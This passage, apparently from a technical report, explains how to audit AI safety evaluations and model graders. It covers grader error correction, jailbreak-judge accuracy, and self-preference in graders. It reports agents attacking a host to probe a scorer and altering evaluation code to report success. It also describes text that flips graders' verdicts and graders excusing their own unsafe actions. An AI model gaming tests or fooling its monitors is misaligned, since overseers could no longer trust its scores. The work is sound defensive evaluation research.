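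Broken tasks can also lead to bad behaviour. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the test's scorer rather than stealing answer keys. It also concluded that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake. Kirgis and colleagues list other cases in which agents looked up answers or altered evaluation code to make it report success. Developers therefore have to make sure that the answers and scoring code are right and keep both out of the model's reach.

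### The checks and what they cost

Before the official evaluation, the developer should freeze the evaluation code, the scoring rules and the rules for discarding runs. In the logging item, the analyst dropped three of the six flagged runs because the rule file had arrived late. A rule fixed in advance would also apply to runs that passed. If the file also arrived late in 90 of the 180 passing runs, dropping those too would leave 3 violations in 93 runs, and the rate would return to 3.2%.

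Freezing the test code takes almost no effort if the code works. If someone finds a bug halfway through, the developer has to fix it, label the new version and score every run again, and may have to repeat the runs. The developer should publish the old and new scores side by side, because even a correct fix can change the outcome. Liu found that an announced fix to one customer-service test moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

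The next check is a log of every change, with its author, date and reason. Standard version-control software already records most of this, so completing the log takes only a few extra minutes per change. The log also needs to show whether a model wrote the code, since the software may list only the employee who submitted it. With such a log, a reader of the Opus 4.6 disclosure could see how many changes the model made to its own test code and which could have affected a score.

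Evaluators also need to check that the actions in a transcript were the agent's own before using them to judge its conduct. In the flight-booking test, the scoring code carried out the correct actions to compare results, and the software recorded them as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence.

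Someone who did not use the model for the work should then review each change that could affect a score. An engineer who asked the model for a fix has already read its explanation and may be inclined to believe it. The review has to cover time limits, error handling and tool setup as well as the scoring itself. Forty changes at half an hour each would take 20 hours of a skilled engineer's time, which is hard to spare in the week before a release.

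This review will miss some faults. Liu thinks a review of any single component would probably have missed all four errors in the study, because they arose where separately written components met. The reviewer should therefore also follow a few dozen runs from the first prompt to the recorded score. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that studying agents' activity has helped it guard against problems that would undermine its claims about what models can do. It is best to do this on a small trial run before the full evaluation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found actual test problems in one official agent's instructions only after it had finished evaluating the agent.

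Rerunning an older model with known results takes about as much work as testing one more model, if the older model is still available. Rescoring its saved transcripts takes much less work and catches some of the same faults. When Liu rescored four old sets of transcripts with a newer version of the software, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the software had rebuilt the test with some of its tools missing. The software still printed scores as usual, but anyone who compared them with the old ones would have noticed the problem immediately.

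Small faults are harder to catch this way because results vary by chance. If a model's true violation rate is 3%, 200 runs can easily give a rate anywhere from 1% to 5%. An older model may also fail to trigger the fault. In the flight-booking test, the code scored 98% of the runs by the agent built for that test, so rerunning that agent would have revealed almost nothing about the general-purpose agent.

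Made-up runs with known answers fill part of this gap. Chen checked that the scoring code passed the model solution and failed an agent that did nothing. For the logging item, a developer could write one transcript where the model stops the logging, one where it leaves the logging alone and one that ends in a crash, then see how the code scores each. This might take a day. Chen also planted faults in the scoring code, and the checks caught 54 of the 57 that made it behave differently from correct code, with no false alarms on the repaired version. The method did not transfer to a second benchmark, so a developer should expect to adapt it to each test.

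The check that takes the most work is to have an outside team rebuild one test from its written description, without copying the developer's code, and compare the results. This could take weeks for a test with many tools and simulated users, so it makes sense to choose the test that matters most to the release decision. A team with less time can rewrite only the scoring code and apply it to the saved transcripts. Liu found errors in two leaderboards this way in a few days, without running a model, and the maintainers of one confirmed the three errors in theirs within five weeks. The code and transcripts for both leaderboards were public. A developer cannot safely publish transcripts that explain how to make a weapon, so for those tests it would have to give the outside team confidential access.

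## Measuring how often the model grader is wrong

Evaluation code can work perfectly and still produce a false result if the grader misjudges a transcript. In the logging item, the rule file might arrive on time and the software record every verdict correctly, while the grader passes runs in which the model switched off the logging. To measure how often this happens, people have to read some of the same transcripts and compare their verdicts with the grader's.

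### The four possible outcomes

Suppose the developer now has 2,000 transcripts of the logging item, and the model broke the rule in 40 of them. The grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. It therefore flags 28 of the 40 bad transcripts and, by mistake, about 20 of the 1,960 acceptable ones.

| | Truly bad | Truly acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 28 | 20 | 48 |
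| Grader passes it | 12 | 1,940 | 1,952 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is 28 of 40 (70%) in the first column. Specificity is 1,940 of 1,960 (99%) in the second. The top row gives precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are actually bad, which is 28 of 48 (58%). Precision depends on how common the bad behaviour is. If 400 of the 2,000 transcripts were bad, the same grader would flag 280 of them and about 16 acceptable ones, and its precision would be 95%.

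Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a grader when bad behaviour is rare. This grader is right 98.4% of the time, but a grader that passed every transcript would be right 98% of the time.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The developer does not know that 40 transcripts are bad. It knows only that the grader flagged 48 of 2,000, or 2.4%. That rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

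flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the right-hand side turns it into true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Moving the last term across and dividing gives the corrected rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the logging item, this is (0.024 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.69, or about 2%, which matches the 40 bad transcripts. The uncorrected 2.4% was fairly close only because the 20 false alarms happened to offset the 12 misses.

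*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model graders, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled.

The formula works only if the grader does better than random guessing, because otherwise its denominator is zero or negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition explicitly. The corrected rate can also be negative, when the grader flags fewer transcripts than would be expected from its false alarms alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction outside safety testing, sets such results to zero. A reader who sees a corrected rate of zero should therefore ask for the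 flagged rate too.

When bad behaviour is rare, a small error in the specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. With the same 48 flags and the same sensitivity, a specificity of 99.5% would give a corrected rate of 2.7%, and 98% would give 0.6%. The reviewer study measured specificity on 94 cases, and its grader got 91 right. That result is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from about 91% to 99%, a range too wide to be useful for the logging item. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 acceptable transcripts.

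A quicker method is to have people read all 48 flagged transcripts, which takes four hours at five minutes each. They find the 20 false alarms directly, so they no longer need to estimate the specificity. They can then estimate the total number of violations by dividing the 28 confirmed ones by the sensitivity, which gives 28 / 0.70 = 40. The sensitivity is the only remaining unknown, but it can't be estimated from the flagged transcripts alone.

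### Finding what the grader missed

A developer that stops after reading the flagged transcripts would report 28 violations in 2,000, or 1.4%. Because this figure still leaves out the 12 misses, it is further from the true rate than the raw 2.4%, even though it looks more careful.

Reviewers can't tell how many transcripts are bad by checking only the flagged ones. Suppose that 280 transcripts, or 14% of the total, were bad and the grader caught only 10% of them. It would again flag 28 bad transcripts and about 20 acceptable ones, so the reviewers would see the same results as before.

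People can check the grader by reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Reading 300 of the 1,952 would take 25 hours and, on average, turn up about two of the 12 bad ones. Each bad transcript has an 85% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of finding none is about 0.85^12, or 14%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 430.

A check that finds no violations still sets a limit on the number of misses. By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* passed transcripts contains no violations, we can be 95% confident that the true rate among all passed transcripts is below 3/*n*. This is because, if a share *r* of them are bad, the chance of drawing *n* good ones in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *r* is about 3. For a sample of 300, the limit is 1%, or about 20 of the 1,952 passed transcripts. The developer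 could then report 28 confirmed violations and say that there might be up to 20 more, which would mean a sensitivity as low as 58%.

If the sample contains violations, the developer can scale up the count to estimate the total. If 2 of 300 sampled transcripts contain violations, the estimate for the whole pile is 13, but the true number could be from 2 to about 47. Random sampling is an inefficient way to measure sensitivity because most of the transcripts that reviewers read contain no violations.

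Planting known bad transcripts is more efficient. The developer collects, say, 50 transcripts that people agree are violations, mixes them with the real ones in the same format, and counts how many the grader flags. It removes the planted transcripts before calculating the result. If the grader flags 35 of the 50, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Dividing the 28 confirmed violations by the two ends of that interval gives between 35 and 50 bad transcripts, so the true rate is between 1.7% and 2.5%.

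Planted cases give a reliable error rate only if they are about as hard to recognise as real ones. A transcript in which the model writes that it is killing the logging process is much easier to recognise than one in which it restarts the process with a setting that discards the records. A developer that plants only the first kind will overestimate the grader's accuracy. Real violations from earlier models are a good source, but they include only the ones somebody noticed. It makes sense to use a random sample as well, since it can turn up a kind of violation that nobody thought to plant.

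Human readers also make mistakes, and the same method can test them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested two annotators on 12 replies known to be harmful before relying on their labels. One recognised all 12 and the other recognised 11. With so few cases, even an annotator with a perfect score could still miss about a fifth of harmful replies. The annotators later agreed on 75 of 80 difficult replies. In two of the five disagreements, an opening refusal had misled one annotator into overlooking the harmful content after it. For this reason, at least two people should independently label each transcript in a calibration set.

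### How accurate safety graders have been

Most published measurements concern jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. The grader receives the request and the reply and labels the reply as harmful or not.

Gao compared four graders with people on 596 replies from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and model replies. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao used the majority verdict, which was "harmful" for 45% of the replies. One grader was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for this task. The other three were small general chat models given short grading instructions. The specificities and flagged shares below are calculated from Gao's reported figures.

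| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Share of replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 90% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 57% | 3% |

Depending on the grader, a developer could report a harmful rate of 53% or 3% for the same replies. In a safety evaluation, the lower figures are the dangerous ones. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision to correct for false alarms, but notes that this does not account for harmful replies the grader missed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction would lower the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, although the true rate is 45%. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, so better wording might have raised the chat models' sensitivity.

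*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods, from simply asking to automated searches for prompts that work. They collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the labels from four graders built for safety work: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for every combination of model and attack, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests.

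The same classifier was right 90% of the time on Gao's data. Part of the difference comes from which replies were tested. Gao used HarmBench's validation set, which its developers had built to check this classifier. In the other study, people labelled only replies that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save money, since the great majority of attacks fail and produce an obvious refusal. But it removed the easy cases, so the four graders would have scored much higher if they had been tested on all the models' replies.

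The selection also means that the study provides little evidence about how often graders miss harmful replies. Nobody labelled the harmful replies that StrongREJECT overlooked, so the measured sensitivity of the other four graders applies only to those it caught. The graders are also specialised and fairly old by the standards of 2026, so the result does not show that a current frontier model would do as badly.

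The study does show well how false alarms accumulate. People agreed with StrongREJECT's flag only about one time in five, judging 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. The study gives these shares as "78%" and "22%", but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the total. The researchers also report that the count falls as the harm score rises, which fits a mostly harmless set.

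One of the attacks, best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. A grader with a specificity of 99% would raise about 100 false alarms over 10,000 harmless replies, and testers commonly count an attack as successful if a single reply is flagged. In one comparison, best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack but was the weakest once the researchers corrected for precision.

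Using several graders did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four graders were almost unanimous but still disagreed with people. A developer can use disagreement between graders to find transcripts worth reading, but still needs human labels even when the graders agree.

### Wording that changes the verdict

A grader should give the same verdict on the same content, however politely the model presents it. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in September in *Style Over Substance*, using 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. They added a fixed piece of text, such as a disclaimer or a moral warning, before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. They counted how many correct verdicts changed and compared this with how often each grader gave different verdicts on identical text.

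The largest effect on a language model came from a sentence declining to help, followed by an offer to speak hypothetically. When this came before the harmful text, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 of its 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", or 19.9%. It contradicted itself 0.5% of the time. Llama Guard 4, a model that companies use to filter harmful content, changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when the text was described as being for a university security course. Most of the other graders changed few of their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4% after the refusal sentence, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed at most 1.2% with any addition.

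Asking the grader again did not help much, because it repeated most of its errors. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's figure fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Changing the instructions helped much more. The first version already included a warning that a reply could begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. With a shorter version, in which the grader was instructed to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content, the figure fell to 1.7%.

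The graders in this study were small or mid-range models, and the researchers added the text themselves. The model under test could produce similar text without intending to deceive, for instance if its developer had trained it to add more disclaimers. Suppose the new version of the model in the logging item does this, and the grader loses 20% of its correct flags as a result. The grader's sensitivity would fall from 70% to 56%, so it would catch about 22 of the 40 violations instead of 28, and the model would appear to have improved even though its behaviour had not changed.

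Someone who can inspect the grader's internal parameters can mislead it more effectively. Gao's added sentences had almost no effect on the HarmBench classifier, but Gao then used its published parameters to search for short strings of text that would mislead it, and reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts.

### Graders that stop using a category

Graders often choose between several labels, which allows a different kind of failure. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same instructions and the same sets of 900 replies to jailbreak prompts, and had them label each reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

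In one set, Llama-3.1-8B never used the "compliance" label, which the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had given to 128 replies. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 96 of those replies evasions and the other 32 refusals, so it recorded no successful attacks. It still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the set. Refusals were so common that a grader that labeled every reply a refusal would have reached 71.6% agreement.

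Two other models of similar size, gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B, also labeled most of the compliant replies "evasion". Bin Safi suggests that the instructions contributed to this. The instructions described evasion as retreating into fiction, role-play or general education, and many of the attacks asked for harmful information inside a story or a history lesson. Small models that had to answer with a single word may have reacted to the story and ignored the harmful information in it.

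Checking for this failure takes almost no work, because the evaluation code already has the labels and only has to count them. If a grader reports 180 evasions and no compliance, someone should read the evasions. The method works best with several graders and a category that is fairly common. It would be weak for the logging item, where zero violations might be the correct count.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference grader, may have missed harmful replies too. Human labellers put compliance at about 28% on a small sample of the same set, while Gemini put it at about 15% on those items. The sample was too small to establish the true rate, but a developer that validates one model grader against another could easily repeat the second grader's mistakes.

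### When graders agree with people

Other results are much better. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label replies in ten languages as safe, unsafe or invalid. On a sample of 300 replies, they report a 4.6% discrepancy between the grader and people. The grader was harsher, which is preferable in a safety test. But 4.6% of 300 is about 14 replies, and the models in the study gave unsafe replies to between 5% and 22% of the prompts. The sample may have contained as few as 15 unsafe replies, too few to measure well what share of them the grader catches.

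In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one grader's agreement with people varied widely across the models it graded. They built a set of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation and had people check two graders' verdicts on replies from five target models. One grader, a small GPT model, agreed with people on 91% of the replies from GPT-4.1-mini and 89% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only 13% of those from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. All of its errors on the DeepSeek replies were misses, so it caught at most 13% of the harmful ones. The other grader, Llama Guard, agreed with people on 77% of the DeepSeek replies but flagged 60% of the harmless ones.

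The grader's ability explains some of these differences. Gao's worst results and Bin Safi's both come from small general models, while a classifier of moderate size did well on the task it was trained for. In Bin Safi's study, Claude Opus 5 agreed with the reference grader on 117 of the 128 replies that grader had called compliant, and called 62 others compliant too. The instructions also matter, as GPT-4o-mini's large improvement shows. But neither factor can explain Song and colleagues' result, where only the model under test changed.

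The rest of the variation in accuracy comes from the replies being graded. Graders do well when most replies are flat refusals or plain compliance and resemble those in the validation set. They do worse when a model half-complies, hides the answer in a story or writes in an unfamiliar style. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the added text changed a third or more of GPT-4o-mini's and Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on disinformation, where the added sentences blend in with the prose, but none of their verdicts on malware and hacking, where the harmful content is often code.

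All of these studies used written replies or conversations. In an agent's transcript, the violation may be a single command among hundreds, so a developer that tests agents has to measure its grader's error rate on agents' transcripts.

### Comparing two models with one grader

Developers usually want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why measuring the grader's errors once and applying the same correction to both models can be worse than applying no correction, even though it would save a lot of reading.

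Suppose the old and new models both break the logging rule in 2% of runs, but the new one describes its actions more smoothly, so the grader catches 40% of its violations instead of 70%. The grader's specificity is 99% for both. It flags 2.4% of the old model's transcripts and 1.8% of the new one's. If the developer corrects both rates using the sensitivity and specificity measured on the old model, it estimates violation rates of 2% and 1.1%. The new model then appears to break the rule little more than half as often as the old one, although the true rates are equal.

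The correction widens the false gap from 0.6 to almost 0.9 percentage points because it divides every difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is known as Youden's J. For the grader in the example, J is 0.69. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies any error.

Fiedler found large differences of this kind in real data. Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to university-level biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. On these questions, a comparison that assumed the same grader error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. The questions had known right answers. Judging whether an agent acted deceptively is harder, and the grader may also favour work from its own model family.

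An alternative called PPI++ relies less on the grader. It starts from the rate people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it based on the difference between the grader's flagged rates in the full set and in the sample. It gives the grader's verdicts little weight if the grader is poor. PPI++ performed better than the standard correction in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs labelled transcripts from every model in the comparison.

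That requirement is hard to avoid anyway, because a developer cannot know whether the error rates are the same for two models until it has measured them for both. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its uncertainty. Even when that difference looks small, a close result between the models remains doubtful, because a slight remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

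## Testing whether a model is lenient towards its own work

A grader's sensitivity can depend on which model produced the transcripts, and the most worrying case is a model grading its own. Suppose the new model in the logging item also grades the results. The developer measured its sensitivity at 70% using planted violations from older models, so nobody knows how often the new model flags its own violations.

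### Three reasons for a good grade

The new model may give itself a good grade because its work is good or because it grades all work leniently. Self-preference is only the part of the grade that neither reason explains.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competing one in 99.4% of comparisons. Much of this preference was deserved, since the eight graders together put its answers first 69% of the time. To separate leniency from deserved preference, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer. Opus 5 ranked its answers almost one place higher than the others did. The average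 gap for all eight models was 1.22 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was nearly three.

This comparison also reveals bias in a weak model. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 19% of comparisons, but its answers were the worst of the eight, and it still ranked them a third of a place higher than the other models did. Ranks are more useful here than scores because some graders are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other models did, yet ranked them more than two places higher.

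The study had no independent standard of quality because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. When a model disagreed with the other seven about its own answer, it may therefore sometimes have been right.

### Counting wrongly passed failures

Computer code offers a firmer standard because a program can establish whether it works. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure self-preference against such a standard with a ratio:

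ratio = share of its own failures that the grader wrongly passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Both shares are 1 minus the grader's sensitivity, so a grader that catches 50% of its own violations and 70% of other models' violations has a ratio of 50/30, or about 1.7. The denominator excludes models from the grader's own family. For those models, the researchers calculate a second ratio, whose numerator covers the family's violations but not the grader's own.

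Twelve models each wrote solutions to 177 programming problems. Each model then judged whether all twelve models' solutions, including its own, would pass a total of 5,685 tests. Seven of the twelve graders were lenient towards their own work.

| Grader | Accuracy | Ratio for its own code | Ratio for its family's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
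| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader and had by far the highest ratio. An accurate grader can have a high ratio because it makes few mistakes on other models' work, which makes the denominator tiny. Suppose a grader gives 12,000 verdicts, 1,000 on each of twelve models, including itself. The eleven other models, all unrelated to it, fail 400 tests each, and the grader wrongly passes 1% of those failures, or 44. Its own code fails 200 tests, and it wrongly passes 20% of them, or 40. The ratio is 20, but if the grader makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is above 99%, with 84 wrong verdicts out of 12,000.

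A low ratio can be just as misleading. A grader that passes 60% of other models' failures and 66% of its own has a ratio of 1.1, but it is nearly useless. A developer should therefore publish both shares along with the ratio.

GPT-5's result may arise because its failures are harder for any grader to spot, since a strong programmer's mistakes tend to be subtle. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the solutions into groups by how often the twelve graders judged them correctly, and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. It was zero in the easiest group, which may only mean that GPT-5 had no failures there. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group and 2.0 in the next hardest, so difficulty accounts for much of its apparent bias.

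The effect was much smaller on simple formatting rules, such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with detailed scoring criteria. Many of the criteria require judgement, so the researchers used the majority vote of five graders from different model families as the standard. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by almost 11 points out of 100 compared with how it treated the other models. GPT-5 raised its own by 4 to 5 points, which could change its place in a ranking of leading models. The two Claude models showed no self-preference on this test, and the two Llama models graded themselves more harshly than they graded others.

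Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit. This matters because a safety grader's instructions mostly describe faults, such as stopping the log, misleading the user or exceeding permissions.

### Separating favouritism from difficulty

A grader may also pass its own mistakes because it fails to detect them. A model that got a question wrong probably has trouble identifying the right answer. When it has to choose between its own answer and a correct one, it may choose at random, and it would then pick its own answer half the time without any bias towards itself.

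In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (ICML 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues introduced a control for question difficulty. They took questions that the grader had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to choose its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. The question is just as hard in the second comparison, but the grader has no work of its own to favour.

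On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 42%. With the control, only the difference of 23 percentage points counts as self-preference. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33% of the time and other models' about 38% of the time, so it showed no self-preference.

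Over 37,448 comparisons, the researchers attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the grader's uncertainty, which leaves 10.4%. About half of the earlier results they reproduced lost statistical significance. (The paper's abstract describes the 89.6% differently, as the share covered by the results that stay significant, but the body and conclusion support the first reading.)

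The reduction in measured bias varied widely between models. On the maths problems it averaged 98.8%, but it exceeded 100% for seven of the 11 models because they preferred other models' wrong answers to their own. In the average, these models offset others that did favour themselves. Qwen2.5 72B kept 37% of its measured bias on the maths problems, and Llama 3.3 70B kept 36% on MMLU. Larger models tended to keep more.

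Self-preference still appears after the control, mainly in larger models and on tests of knowledge, instruction following and translation. How much remains is less certain. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the grader chose between two answers in every test. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in that format than when a grader checks one output against a list of criteria, as safety graders usually do. They also tried several controls for ability, including one limited to tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed. They report that these controls weakened the effect in some cases but never removed it.

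*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only answers of roughly equal quality. Two outside models scored every answer, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They then compared how often a grader picked its own answer with a baseline from pairs containing none of its answers. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were often more biased. The pairing is imperfect. The two outside models' scores had a correlation of only 0.66, and on a deliberately difficult sample, their sorting into equal and unequal pairs matched that of human experts 80% of the time.

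The right fix for missed violations depends on why the grader misses them. An unrelated grader would remove favouritism. But if the grader misses violations because they are hard to recognise, an unrelated grader of similar ability would miss them too, and the developer needs a stronger grader or human readers.

### The same action, presented as the grader's own

In all of these studies, the grader received finished outputs. But with software agents, the model often writes a patch (a set of changes to a program) and the user then asks it, in the same conversation, whether the patch is safe to use. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the model's verdict. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

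The researchers kept the action the same and varied where it appeared. In the baseline, the user shows the model a patch in a fresh conversation and asks for a rating. In the second setting, the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the third, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply. They tested ten models from three developers, and all of them showed self-attribution bias in at least some settings.

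The clearest figures come from programming problems with tests that establish whether a patch works. They are given as AUROC, the chance that a grader rates a randomly chosen good patch above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the grader rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the grader's earlier message, and 0.89 when the grader wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The grader therefore misordered about one pair in 100 in the first case and about 11 pairs in 100 in the last. These figures appear to describe GPT-5 rating its own patches, not an average of the ten models.

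Most of the drop in AUROC came from bad patches, whose ratings rose when GPT-5 rated its own work, while the ratings of good patches changed less. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same three arrangements, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer that tests its grader only on another model's work could therefore conclude that the arrangement is harmless.

In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher rating given to its own action, were five to ten times less common. In one of the coding tests, graders were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own.

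Telling the grader who had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh conversation, Khullar and colleagues told the grader that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. The bias seems to depend on where the action appears in the conversation. It also depends on whether the grader produced the action, although in the computer-use scenarios the researchers found some effect even when it hadn't.

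The tasks were short and fairly simple. The researchers did not test agents on long jobs, and outside the programming problems they had few independent labels to show which rating was right.

### What Anthropic's own test can detect

Anthropic reported a self-preference test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A small Claude model, different from all the graders, produced transcripts of an agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as expanding its own permissions or misleading the user. Each grader scored how safely the agent had behaved. The prompt attributed the transcript to Claude or to another frontier model, and Anthropic measured whether the Claude label led to more lenient scores.

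Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed some favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts with the Claude label by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

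This is a reasonable test of what a label does, and the results for the stronger models fit what Khullar and colleagues found when they named the author. But Anthropic deliberately gave graders only transcripts they had not produced, to keep recognition from confusing the result, so the test could not show whether a grader favours its own work when it recognises the style. The test also could not detect self-attribution bias, because the actions under review were not in the graders' own earlier messages.

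There is some evidence that it matters whether a grader recognises its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight graders to guess whether they had written each piece of code. The graders' ratio was 1.9 for their own code that they recognised and 0.7 for their own code that they didn't. This is only a correlation, since the code they recognised may have differed in other ways, but it concerns the part of the problem that Anthropic's test excludes.

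As in the behavioural audit, a small average shift can hide rare, large errors. If a grader lowered its risk score by the full 10 points in one transcript out of 50 and scored the other 49 normally, the average shift would be 0.2 points. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing how many transcripts went from unacceptable to acceptable when it changed the label.

### When labels do matter

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find a consistent effect from labels alone. To remove writing style from the comparison, the researchers had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 instead of writing anything. The models then scored the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence.

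When the graders were not told who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and grader strictness and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores. The researchers then added labels, some true and some false. On average, a selection labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than one attributed to another language model, regardless of who had made it. The difference was in the same direction for all ten graders. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's.

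Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier results comes from the difference in task. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the overall score shifted by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale, or 2% of the range, which is close to the upper limit that Anthropic reported for its Opus models. The feasibility score moved slightly in the other direction. Neither task has a right answer, so a grader can be swayed more easily than when it checks whether a patch works.

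The wording of the label may also matter. When Ansari and colleagues showed the graders the actual name of the model behind each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Most of the bias in their study was therefore present without any label.

For the logging item, a label probably has little effect on whether the grader decides that the model stopped the log. It could have a larger effect on whether the grader finds the final message misleading, which depends more on judgement. Authors' names are easy to remove from the grader's prompt, so there is little reason to risk leaving them in.

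### What leniency does to the result

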